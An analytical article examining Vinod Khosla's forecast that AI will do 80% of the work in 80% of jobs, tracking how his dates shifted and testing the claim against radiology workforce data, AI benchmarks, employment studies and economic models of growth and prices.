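# Vinod Khosla's forecast that AI will do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs

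## What Khosla forecast, and how the date has moved

Vinod Khosla is an Indian-American venture capitalist and an early backer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He forecasts that artificial intelligence will be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. He expects this to make most goods and services very cheap, and thinks government policy will determine whether ordinary people benefit. He has repeated the forecast since 2023 in interviews, slides, articles and one long essay. The versions differ on what AI will do, and their dates range from 2028 to 2049.

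Khosla co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in 1982 and started his own firm, Khosla Ventures, in 2004 (Albergotti, 2023, *Vinod Khosla on how AI will 'free humanity'*). In 2019 he became the first venture investor in OpenAI. He paid $50 million for 5% of the company, according to Entrepreneur India's *Vinod Khosla's AI Vision*, consistent with the $1 billion valuation he confirmed in a Fortune interview, *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026). The investment was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years, and he sent his fund's investors a letter apologizing for it. His interviewer put OpenAI's value in March 2026 at a few hundred billion dollars. Later investors will have diluted his 5%, but even a 1% stake would be worth billions.

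Khosla therefore profits if customers and investors believe that AI will take over most work. But he held that belief before he had the stake, and was already writing about AI replacing doctors and teachers in January 2012. His habits as an investor may matter more when interpreting his forecast. He told Albergotti that for projects like AI and fusion "the probability of success almost doesn't matter", because an investor can lose only the money he put in and may gain many times as much. That is a sound way to pick investments, but the size of the possible gain doesn't make a dated forecast more likely to be right.

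Much of the confusion about the forecast comes from mixing up jobs with tasks, and ability with use. A job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. An accountant, for example, reconciles ledgers, prepares tax returns and calms clients who face an audit. If AI does the first two well and the third badly, the job shrinks or changes but does not vanish. *Capability* is what AI could do if someone used it, and *displacement* is people losing paid work because machines do it instead. AI can be capable of work well before it displaces people, because employers, laws and customers all affect what it is actually used for. Khosla gave Fortune the example of Germany, where he said shops may not use robots on Sundays because human staff may not work then.

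### Three readings of "80% of 80%"

Khosla states the forecast most fully in his essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, which his firm, Khosla Ventures, published on 20 September 2024, according to the date in its *Thought Provoking*. He estimates that AI will be able to do "possibly 80% of 80% of all jobs" within 25 years. His examples include oncologists, chip designers and farm workers. He adds that AI's ability to do a job "does not mean all societies will allow it". He expects each country to decide for itself, with little input from technologists.

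The phrase "80% of 80% of all jobs" can mean several things. For example, an economy of 100 jobs, each 40 hours a week, has 4,000 hours of work a week.

- **80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs.** AI takes over 32 hours in each of 80 jobs, or 2,560 hours. That is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64% of all work. Eighty people have 8 hours left each and twenty keep their full week.
- **64% of jobs, done entirely.** AI does 64 jobs from start to finish, and 36 people carry on as before.
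- **80% of jobs, done entirely.** AI does 80 jobs and leaves 20.

The first two readings have AI doing the same total amount of work, but they could affect workers very differently. If AI does most of the tasks in most jobs, everyone could keep their job and work a shorter week. Employers could instead pool the remaining 1,440 hours into 36 full-time posts, which would put 64 people out of work (assuming the total amount of work stays fixed, which economists would dispute). Doing whole jobs is also harder for AI than doing most of the tasks in them, because it must be able to do every task.

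The 80/80 forecast is best understood as a claim about tasks, the reading that Khosla's written versions favor. His own summary of *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* says AI can perform "80% of the work in 80% of all jobs", and he uses nearly the same words later in the full essay. City AM's *OpenAI investor calls for tax overhaul as AI reshapes jobs market* also reports his forecast as 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. He is looser in conversation. He told Fortune in March 2026 that "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs" would be within AI's reach. The two figures are consistent only if he was thinking of 80% of 80%, or 64%, and dropped one of the 80s, and even then he was describing whole jobs.

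The 64% figure also depends on counting every job equally and on AI doing nothing in the other 20% of jobs. In his June 2026 Financial Times article *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, Khosla wrote of 80% of the "economically valuable" work. That suggests weighting work by its economic value, so that an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a cleaner's. He has not said which weighting he would accept as a test.

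Khosla probably revised the essay after publishing it. Royle (2024), in *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work*, quoted it four days after it appeared, giving the estimate as "80% of 80% of all jobs, maybe more", with no mention of 25 years. The version now online has "possibly" and no "maybe more". Khosla may also have added the 25-year horizon to that sentence later, though he had used the same horizon in an interview 18 months before the essay.

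### From 25 years to about 2030

Four more sources give dates for the forecast. Roberts's *Billionaire AI investor Vinod Khosla's advice to college students* (2023) covers a talk at a Wall Street Journal conference. Khosla's 2025 slides, also titled *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, give separate dates for expert and manual work. Lutz's *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs* (2025) and New India Abroad's *AI could replace 80% of work in most jobs* both quote podcasts from 2025.

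| Date | Source | What Khosla forecast | Implied year | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Albergotti | AI capable of 80% of all jobs in 25 years | 2048 | Capability |
| October 2023 | Roberts | 80% of 80% of all jobs within 10 years | 2033 | Job loss, in the reporter's words |
| September 2024 | Khosla Ventures essay | 80% of the work in 80% of jobs over 25 years | 2049 | Capability |
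| May 2025 | Khosla's slides | 80% of 80% of expert work, then of manual work | Before 2030; around 2030 | Capability |
| July 2025 | Lutz | 80% of any economically valuable job within five years | 2030 | Capability, reported as job loss |
| 2025 | New India Abroad | Most of the work in 80% of jobs within three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Capability |
| March 2026 | Fortune | "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds", starting about 2030 | About 2030 | Capability, with job loss alongside |
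| June 2026 | Financial Times | 80% of valuable work for 80% of jobs; mass underemployment by the next decade | None for capability | Both |

Khosla moved the date 15 years earlier during 2023, 16 years later in the essay, and then almost two decades earlier in the eight months before the slides. It has stayed near 2030 since May 2025.

The date may have moved back and forth partly because Khosla was talking about different kinds of work. In the essay he expects AI software to take over whole job functions probably within a decade, with robots 5 to 10 years behind. A ten-year forecast for office work and a 25-year forecast for all work, including farm and assembly line work, could therefore both be right. But this doesn't explain the slides, where he expects AI to be able to do most of the work of retail clerks, farm workers and assembly line workers "around 2030", hardly later than that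 of accountants and chip designers. The lag between software and robots has nearly disappeared, and the slides give no reason for the change. So he has in fact brought his forecast forward, most of all for physical work.

He has also become more confident. In the essay he wrote "possibly". On one of the 2025 podcasts he said "almost certainly, with no doubt". In the Financial Times he was "certain", but he gave no year for the capability, only "faster than most believe". The best source for holding him to a date is probably the March 2026 interview, which has a full transcript. The podcast quotations are less reliable, because New India Abroad printed one sentence in two different wordings and Fortune used generative AI to help draft Lutz's report.

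Nearly all these versions are about what AI will be able to do. Khosla usually says the work "can be done" or is "capable of being done" by AI. Reporters often turn this into a forecast of job losses. Roberts quoted only the words "80% of 80% of all jobs" from the forecast in the October 2023 talk, and added in his own words that AI would make those jobs obsolete. According to the headline on Lutz's report, AI will replace 80% of jobs by 2030. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, kept the wording about ability, but the headline continues with a promise of advice for life "after mass unemployment".

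The reporters did not invent the job losses, however. Khosla forecasts displacement too, usually in separate sentences, and that date has also moved. In the essay AI eliminates most jobs "over the long haul", after a transition of 10 to 25 years that "could be very messy". By March 2026 he was telling Fortune that the $15 trillion of US output that consists of labor "will mostly go away", and that a child of five would probably never look for a job. He expected the years from 2030 to 2040 to be "really chaotic". Three months later, in the Financial Times, he treated mass underemployment "by the next decade" as a settled matter and asked only whether governments would be ready. (The phrase could mean by 2030 or at some point in the 2030s.)

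The two forecasts need separate tests. AI could reach the 80/80 level in 2030 while employment stayed high, because firms adopt new tools slowly or because people find other work. Khosla acknowledges in the essay that adoption "may be substantially slower" than technical progress. Job losses could also come early, if employers cut staff because they expected AI to gain abilities it did not yet have.

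### The argument of the 2024 essay

The forecast is one step in a longer argument, which starts from what kind of machine AI is and ends in politics.

In the Khosla Ventures essay, Khosla argues that AI will multiply the mind as steam engines multiplied muscle. Before engines, people did physical work with the energy from their food, helped by animals and by devices such as levers and pulleys. Engines let them use coal and oil instead. He considers AI different in kind from the microprocessor, the internet and the mobile phone, which gave the brain better tools but did not multiply it. He concludes that economic history is a poor guide to what comes next, because earlier machines raised demand for workers by making them more productive, whereas AI may surpass workers altogether, and retraining would then help much less. He also expects the change to be faster than the move of Americans out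 of farming, which took three generations. Farming employed over 40% of the US labor force in 1900 and 4% in 1970.

In Khosla's forecast, people stay in charge at first, with a doctor or an engineer overseeing four or five AI "interns" and remaining responsible for critical work. He expects this to be the main arrangement for about a decade and to raise a worker's output two- to fivefold, though in his summary he writes only of "doubling or tripling". As the interns improve, each function would need fewer people, until AI took it over without supervision. Robots would then take over manual work in the same way, perhaps 5 to 10 years behind the software. He imagines a million two-legged robots within ten years and a billion within 25.

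Expertise would then become nearly free. Khosla compares this to the microprocessor, which made computing so cheap that a phone now has power that once cost a fortune. AI would do the same for the skills of doctors, tutors, lawyers and engineers, and make them available at any hour in any country. He thinks the poorer half of the world, about 4 billion people, has the most to gain, because there is no realistic way to train enough human doctors and teachers to reach them.

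Khosla also expects robots to make physical labor cheap and AI to help find metals and other raw materials, so that the fall in costs spreads from services to goods. He calls the result abundance, in which people would work because they want to. In 2024 he placed it "perhaps 25 years ahead", with a three-day working week coming first, in 10 to 20 years.

Khosla argues that whether this becomes a utopia or a dystopia ultimately depends on policy. Left to the market, he writes, AI will probably bring both abundance and wider inequality, because human labor will lose value relative to capital and ideas. A small elite could thrive while most people lose their incomes. Redistribution, perhaps through a universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone, regardless of work or need), would let everyone share the gains. He expects each country to choose its own policy, and wants AI development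 to continue at full speed in the meantime.

Khosla has kept this last step even as his dates have moved. In July 2026, Elon Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036. Khosla replied on X that this would be true "only if the politics permits this great abundance", and linked to his 2024 essay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

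## Testing the forecast against his earlier predictions, AI's abilities and jobs data

Khosla's forecast is for about 2030, so nobody can check it yet. But he has made similar forecasts about doctors since 2012, and the deadline for one of them passed in 2022. Tests of AI models and employment data also give some idea of how far AI is from doing 80% of the work in 80% of jobs.

### Khosla's forecasts about doctors

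In 2012 Khosla told a health technology conference in San Francisco that machines could replace 80% of doctors. Liu, a family doctor in the audience, described the speech in *Vinod Khosla* and mentioned no deadline for the prediction. Khosla considered diagnosis a simple problem for a computer and self-driving cars "two orders of magnitude more complex". Liu wondered where the 80% came from. It seems to come from ranking doctors rather than studying their work. A machine that diagnosed better than 80% of doctors could replace them only if diagnosis were most of their job.

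Khosla set no deadline for the 80% claim, though it is easily confused with a related claim that he did date. In *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?*, he expected that within 10 to 15 years software would give him an opinion "far more accurate" than the average physician's, provided that investment continued and the American Medical Association, the main US doctors' lobby, did not block it. That means 2022 to 2027, though the magazine The New Atlantis gave only "around 2022". He wrote only that average doctors would "eventually" not be needed, and he expected to need the top 10 or 20% of doctors for at least two more decades.

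His forecasts about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, are easier to test. In a 2017 podcast he said the role of the radiologist "will be obsolete in five years", or by 2022, according to a CNBC story quoted in UTM's *AI brings automation to healthcare*.

By 2019 he had changed both the date and the claim. He told an audience in Toronto that any radiologist still practicing in ten years "will be killing patients every day", according to *Venture capitalist*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Walter noted in *Radiologists working in 10 years will be 'killing patients'* that Khosla meant people would on balance be more dangerous than machines at this kind of work. The trade site DOTmed reported that he now thought the timeline was more like 15 years, which would move the deadline to 2034. The ten-year version is a direct quotation, so 2029 is probably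 the fairer date. Khosla also had money at stake, since his firm was an early investor in Zebra Medical Vision, an Israeli company that made AI software for radiology.

The 2017 forecast was wrong. The US had 38,306 practicing radiologists in 2022, up from 34,328 in 2010, according to Yale figures in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The number per 100,000 people also rose slightly, from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology, the profession's US association, reports growth of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

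Radiologists' average pay also rose 6.6% in 2025, to $609,684, while pay for all physicians rose 2%, according to a survey covered in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that employers had 7,469 open radiology postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days.

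High pay and unfilled posts partly reflect a limited supply of radiologists. They train for many years, and the share who leave the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. The shortage shows that AI has not taken over enough of the work to make up for the missing radiologists, but it doesn't prove that AI is useless in radiology.

None of this settles the 2019 claim about whether people or machines make more deadly mistakes. That would require trials that track what happens to patients, and researchers have run very few. MIT researchers looked for trials of the AI tools cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found registered trials for only 0.3% of the radiology tools, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Unless researchers run more of them soon, it may be impossible to tell in 2029 whether Khosla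 was right.

### Why AI has not replaced radiologists

Radiology seemed easy to automate because the images are digital and the task is mostly pattern recognition. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton took a similar view to Khosla's in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists, though he has since explained that he was speaking only about image analysis.

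One reason the job survived is that reading images is only part of it. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. A reader objected in a comment that the study's working day included meals, and that many radiologists do little teaching and few hands-on procedures. For them, reading may well take up more than half the day. That is still short of the 80% of tasks in Khosla's forecast, so AI would have to do a good deal besides reading scans.

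AI tools also do worse in practice than in tests. Their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital they were not trained on, perhaps because that hospital uses different equipment. One radiologist's software mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Most models also look for only a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work.

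Software has a longer track record in reading mammograms (breast X-rays). Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, began paying extra for computer-aided readings in 2001, after promising trials. By 2010, doctors used the software on about 74% of US mammograms. But when researchers compared clinics, those with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In one experiment, specialists caught about half of the cancers with the software's prompts, while others caught 68% without them. Doctors seem to have been less careful when the software flagged nothing. That software was primitive by today's standards, but its record is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of what happens in a clinic.

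Payment and insurance rules also discourage hospitals from letting AI sign reports, even if it is better than their staff. Medicare and Medicaid (the public program for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, so a hospital that let AI sign its reports would lose income. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, and one has a policy clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion", so the hospital would also take on more risk.

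Finally, doctors order more scans when scans get faster. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. US imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, and *AI isn't replacing radiologists* found no layoffs. Something similar may be happening now. Caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025, though partly because the population is aging.

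Khosla generally answers such evidence by saying that he forecasts what AI can do, not what societies will permit. His 2012 article already made an exception for political resistance by doctors, so he didn't invent this answer after the fact. Some people who run hospitals agree that rules are the obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who heads the largest public hospital system in the US, said in March 2026 that he was ready to replace radiologists with AI in some circumstances once regulation allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. Katz is not a neutral judge, because he also wants to spend less on radiologists.

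But the answer covers only the billing, liability and licensing rules, not the drop in accuracy at new hospitals, radiologists' tasks other than reading scans, or the growth in demand. It also fits the 2017 forecast badly, because calling radiologists "obsolete" means that nobody needs them.

Khosla's investments have since moved toward helping radiologists. In May 2024 his firm led a $50 million funding round for Rad AI, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist-founded startup Rad AI raises $50M in Series B financing*. The company's software drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. Rad AI co-founder Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the idea of replacing the profession "didn't really make sense to begin with".

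### What changed in 2026

Europe loosened its rules a little in 2026. In September the Berlin company Vara won EU certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist looking at them, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. This was the first such certification for breast screening, though in 2018 US regulators had allowed software to diagnose a diabetic eye disease on its own. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, and European programs have two people read each one, so the software could eventually do much of this reading.

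That will take time. The software must still send a radiologist every case that isn't clearly normal, and it may not handle patients who already have symptoms. National guidelines can forbid its use, and Vara does not expect screening programs to adopt it right away. The main study behind it instead tested Vara's AI as support for German radiologists, who still read the scans themselves and chose when to use it. Those who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the comparison group.

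US regulators changed less. In January the FDA confirmed that software that analyzes medical images to recommend a diagnosis needs its oversight, as the American College of Radiology explained. In April it rejected arguments for exempting radiology AI from a standard review before sale, AuntMinnie reported. In June, however, it gave "breakthrough" status to a feature that Aidoc is developing to draft preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). This status speeds up a review but is not an approval. Still, one of the better technical arguments against Khosla is that radiology AI needs a separate model for each finding, and a tool like this would remove that need.

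Only about 30% of US radiologists routinely used AI in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York. One of them, Andrew Moriarity, told the site that AI adds work because he has to check what it produces.

### What AI can do in other jobs

Radiology is only one job, and an unusually regulated one. In September 2025, OpenAI published a broader test of AI's abilities called GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their real work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For each task, an AI model and a human expert each produce the finished document. Other experts from the same occupation then judge whether the AI's version is better, worse or about as good, without knowing which is which.

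In the first results, the best model won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI had reported 83% for its GPT-5.4 model, and it has released stronger models since.

GDPval's 83% score is the share of comparisons in which AI did at least as well as an expert, on tasks that come with clear instructions and end in a file. It doesn't measure how much of a working week AI could take over, so it isn't equivalent to Khosla's 80%. An accountant, for example, also has to find out what a client needs, notice that a document is missing and take responsibility for the result. GDPval mostly leaves those parts out. Someone also still has to find the cases where the AI did worse.

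The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole projects instead. Freelancers had already done its 240 projects for pay, in fields like architecture, video animation and game design, taking 29 hours on average. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

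The best agent in the first round succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That score is more than a year old and is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the scoring method is still relevant to Khosla's forecast. An agent that did 80% of every project perfectly and botched the rest could score zero, because a client won't accept a building plan that is only mostly right. So an AI could meet the 80/80 forecast, measured by tasks, and still score very low on this index.

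Neither test covers physical work. OpenAI chose occupations that people do mainly on computers, and the freelance projects are all remote. Khosla's forecast also includes farm and assembly line work, on almost the same timetable, but the evidence for that is much thinner. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over 11 months, but this was one task on one production line. Even within radiology, pay grew fastest in 2025 in interventional radiology, in which doctors carry out procedures by hand.

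### How much people use AI, and what has happened to jobs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an Economic Index that matches conversations with Claude to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. As of the January 2026 edition, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% a year earlier. Use was spreading quickly but was still far from 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. The comparison is rough because the index misses people who use other companies' models, but counts a task once enough people get some help with it, even if they still do most of it themselves.

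Using AI for a task also doesn't guarantee more finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Writing code is one step in producing software, and people still have to decide what to build and then review and test the code. If the same is true in other jobs, AI could do most of the tasks well before employers could manage with far fewer people.

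The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They controlled for changes at each firm, so that a bad year at a software company would not look like an effect of AI. In the November 2025 version, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 16% relative to the least exposed. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Employers may be using AI for the routine work they used to give to beginners, although the timing also fits the end of the hiring boom in technology.

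The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found little effect across the whole workforce. It measures how fast the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and compares that with the early years of computers and the internet. In its first report, in October 2025, the mix was changing only slightly faster than it had during the spread of the internet, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. The two studies are compatible because workers under 26 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. But both sets of results predate the models of 2026, so they can't rule out larger effects since.

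The evidence best supports the forecast as a claim about tasks. The GDPval scores make that claim plausible for office work by 2030, though they don't show how much of each job such tasks make up. The case that AI will do whole jobs looks much weaker, given what happened in radiology and how little coding gains have added to software releases. Employment data give some support to a forecast of fewer openings for beginners, but almost none so far to a forecast of mass job losses. Khosla's record in medicine is a reason to distrust his dates, because he was roughly right that AI would get good at reading scans but badly wrong about how soon that would make radiologists unnecessary.

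## Whether near-free expertise would bring abundance

Khosla expects abundance if AI does 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, and part of this is plausible. Machines that did 64% of all work could multiply output several times over. But near-free expertise would not bring the cost of living close to zero, because doctors' pay is a small part of the cost of health care, wages are only about half the cost of everything Americans produce, and AI can't make more land.

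### What free doctors would save

Khosla has brought this date forward too. Quartz reported that at a Forbes event he expected doctors for everyone within 10 to 15 years, free or "near-free, with the cost of computing", and full adoption in 20 to 25 years. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 he thought the US could build a free doctor for the whole planet in two or three years. In his Financial Times article he put the cost of basic medical care, tutoring and legal aid at "just a few dollars per citizen". At $5 per citizen, the total for the whole country would be under $2 billion.

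In the Khosla Ventures essay, Khosla uses doctors as an example. About a million US doctors earn $300,000 to $400,000 each, or roughly $350 billion in total. If AI cut the price of their expertise by 90%, people would have to use ten times as much for spending to stay the same. Khosla writes that it is "hard to know" whether they would.

Whether near-free expertise would bring abundance depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly the quantity people buy responds to the price. With a constant elasticity *e*, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies the quantity bought by 10^*e* and spending by 10^(*e* − 1).

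| Elasticity | Use of medical expertise | Spending on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times as much | $55 billion |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | $111 billion |
| 1 | 10 times | $350 billion |
| 1.5 | 32 times | $1.1 trillion |

Khosla expects cheaper expertise to raise demand for some services more than others. People won't break more legs because orthopedic care is cheap, and companies won't order ten times as many audits, but many people might use more mental health and preventive care. In the best-known experiment on how price affects the use of medical care, begun in the 1970s, the research organization RAND gave families insurance plans with different charges. It found an elasticity of about 0.2, meaning that a 10% drop in price raised use by about 2%. Patients might respond more strongly to an AI doctor, which would also spare them travel and waiting.

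Patients gain in every row of the table, but the saving is small compared with total health care spending. The US spent about $4.9 trillion on health in 2023, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. Doctors' pay is about 7% of that. The rest includes spending on nurses, hospital buildings, drugs, equipment and administration. Khosla's 90% cut covers some administration, but his $350 billion figure leaves it out, so he probably understates the direct saving. But he told Fortune that procedures like heart surgery would not become near-free.

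Doctors also decide how much of the other 93% their patients need. AI might recommend fewer unnecessary operations, as Khosla hopes, or it might find many more conditions to treat. When scans got faster, doctors ordered more of them, so cheaper diagnosis could well raise total spending.

Khosla also expects the savings from near-free basic services to make the whole economy "deflationary by 2035". Doctors' pay is a little over 1% of US output. If it fell to zero, average prices would fall once, by about 1%, which would cancel roughly seven months of inflation at the Federal Reserve's 2% target. Deflation would require similar savings in most other industries.

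Khosla's case is stronger for poor countries. In a village with no doctor, an AI doctor adds care rather than saving a salary, and the table doesn't include that benefit. But a child with pneumonia needs antibiotics as well as a diagnosis, and somebody still has to make and deliver the drugs.

### Why the other 36% of work matters

If AI does 64% of all work, people still have to do the other 36%, which could limit economic growth. Suppose labor is the only input and every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels. If AI does its 64% at no cost and everyone it displaces moves to the remaining tasks, those tasks will have 1/0.36 = 2.8 times as many workers, so output can rise to at most 2.8 times its original level. Using more AI on the same 64% of tasks would not raise output further, because the tasks people do would still limit it.

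The ceiling is higher if tasks can partly replace one another, as when an engineer runs more computer simulations and builds fewer prototypes. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is 0 for fixed proportions and rises as replacement gets easier. If all tasks count equally, σ is below 1, and AI can do unlimited amounts of the work assigned to it, output can grow by a factor of at most 0.36^(−1/(1 − σ)).

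| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output | Growth if it takes 25 years | Growth if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 times today's | 4.2% a year | 23% a year |
| 0.5 | 7.7 times | 8.5% a year | 50% a year |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit | No limit |

In the essay, Khosla expected annual growth to rise from 2% to 4–6%, "or much higher", over the next 50 years. That is reasonable for a technology that takes 25 years to spread. But he has since moved the 80/80 date to about 2030 and barely changed his growth forecast, which was over 5% in his May 2025 slides. Growth would have to be several times that if employers used AI as soon as it could do the work. If they took decades, 5% would be about right, but mass underemployment "by the next decade" would be much less likely.

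The 2.8-fold gain also requires everyone to keep working full time. With the three-day week that Khosla looks forward to, people would work 60% of today's hours, and output would be only 1.7 times today's level. If the displaced workers stopped working, output wouldn't rise at all under fixed proportions, because the remaining tasks would get no extra workers.

The same formula caps output at 10 times today's level if AI does 90% of the work and 100 times if it does 99%, so a world where people work only if they want to needs AI that does nearly everything. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for very fast growth, treats this as a reason for optimism. It describes the final tasks as the final bottlenecks, so full automation would be hard to square with slow growth. But the 64% in Khosla's forecast is a long way from full automation.

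The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a much fuller model of the same idea. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". In their estimates, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, and the US grew mainly by handing more tasks to machines. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023.

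Jones and Tonetti then project two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones often points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Over that half-century, the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

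I would trust the mechanism here more than the dates.

Jones and Tonetti label their numbers preliminary. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when, a method they call a "heroic measurement". In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that even their fastest scenario reaches only 13% growth by 2040, and predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner. Khosla would presumably agree, since he thinks history is a poor guide to AI. But with faster automation, the economy only reaches the bottleneck sooner, and the bottleneck lasts until AI can do the remaining tasks too.

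Checking AI's work may be one of those tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats human verification as the last weak link, which could hold back growth even if AI did 99% of everything else.

In *We Won’t be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) considers what happens if AI can eventually do all work, including physical work, and computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts, which need not. In this scenario, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as computing power.

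The outcome in Restrepo's model is close to Khosla's abundance, except that labor never becomes free, because computing power is always scarce and a worker is worth the computing that he or she saves. Average wages end up higher than before, while labor's share of total income falls toward zero. Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, does not say when this would happen.

At the other extreme, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by a total of about 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI would profitably affect (4.6%) by an average cost saving of about 14%. Those inputs came from studies of early chatbots, and AI agents can now finish long assignments that those chatbots could not. In October 2026, Acemoglu wrote that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities", in a debate collected in *The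 Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026). Jones and Tonetti note that the economists Aghion and Bunel had already questioned his inputs in 2024 and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his annual rate.

Replacing Acemoglu's 4.6% with Khosla's 64% raises the ten-year gain to only about 9%. To get abundance, AI would have to make each task far cheaper as well as do more tasks. (Acemoglu's method is also meant for small changes, so it would understate the effect of very large savings.)

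### A million dollars per person

Khosla writes in the essay that 5% growth for 50 years could bring GDP per person to about $1 million. His arithmetic is right, since US output per person was about $86,000 in 2024 and that growth would multiply it by 11.5, to about $986,000. Growth of 2% a year would multiply it by 2.7, to about $231,000.

But he applies a growth rate for the whole economy to income per person. If the population grew by 0.5% a year, 5% total growth would raise income per person to about $770,000. That is still nine times today's figure, so the slip matters less than the assumption that growth can stay at 5% for half a century.

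He also doesn't say whether he means *nominal* GDP, which values output at each year's prices, or *real* GDP, which removes the effect of price changes. The forecast is remarkable only if he means real GDP, measured in today's dollars. With 2% real growth and 3% inflation, nominal GDP per person would pass $1 million in 50 years even without AI, but that $1 million would buy only what $231,000 buys now.

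Khosla told Fortune in March 2026 that he did not expect "dramatically increased GDP", because prices would be falling. That could be true of nominal GDP and still be consistent with his forecast of abundance. If prices halved while people bought twice as much, nominal GDP would stay the same and real GDP would double. Real GDP would therefore capture much of the abundance he forecasts, though it would miss some of the value of services that became free.

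### Falling prices and lost wages

In the same interview, Khosla said he suspected that by 2040 an income of $30,000, or maybe $10,000, would buy much more than $100,000 does today. For $10,000 to do that, prices would have to fall by more than 90% in 14 years, or about 15% a year. In the Great Depression, US consumer prices fell less than half as fast, by about a quarter over four years. Khosla gave Entrepreneur India a milder version, in which $10,000 buys by 2050 what $50,000 buys today. That would require prices to fall by about 6% a year for 25 years.

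Free labor could not cause a 90% fall in prices on its own. The $15 trillion of labor that Khosla expects to mostly disappear is about half of US output, and it already includes the wages of people who make materials and machines. If all that labor became free and companies passed on the whole saving, prices would fall by half, and what costs $100,000 today would cost $50,000. It would cost $10,000 only if the other half, which includes profits, rents and the cost of replacing equipment, also fell by 80%.

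Cheaper machines and energy would provide some of that abundance, and Khosla expects both. He also expects income to shift heavily from labor to capital, and proposes taxing capital income. But a company can't give the same saved dollar to customers as a lower price and to shareholders as profit, so the more competition lowers prices, the less capital income there is to tax.

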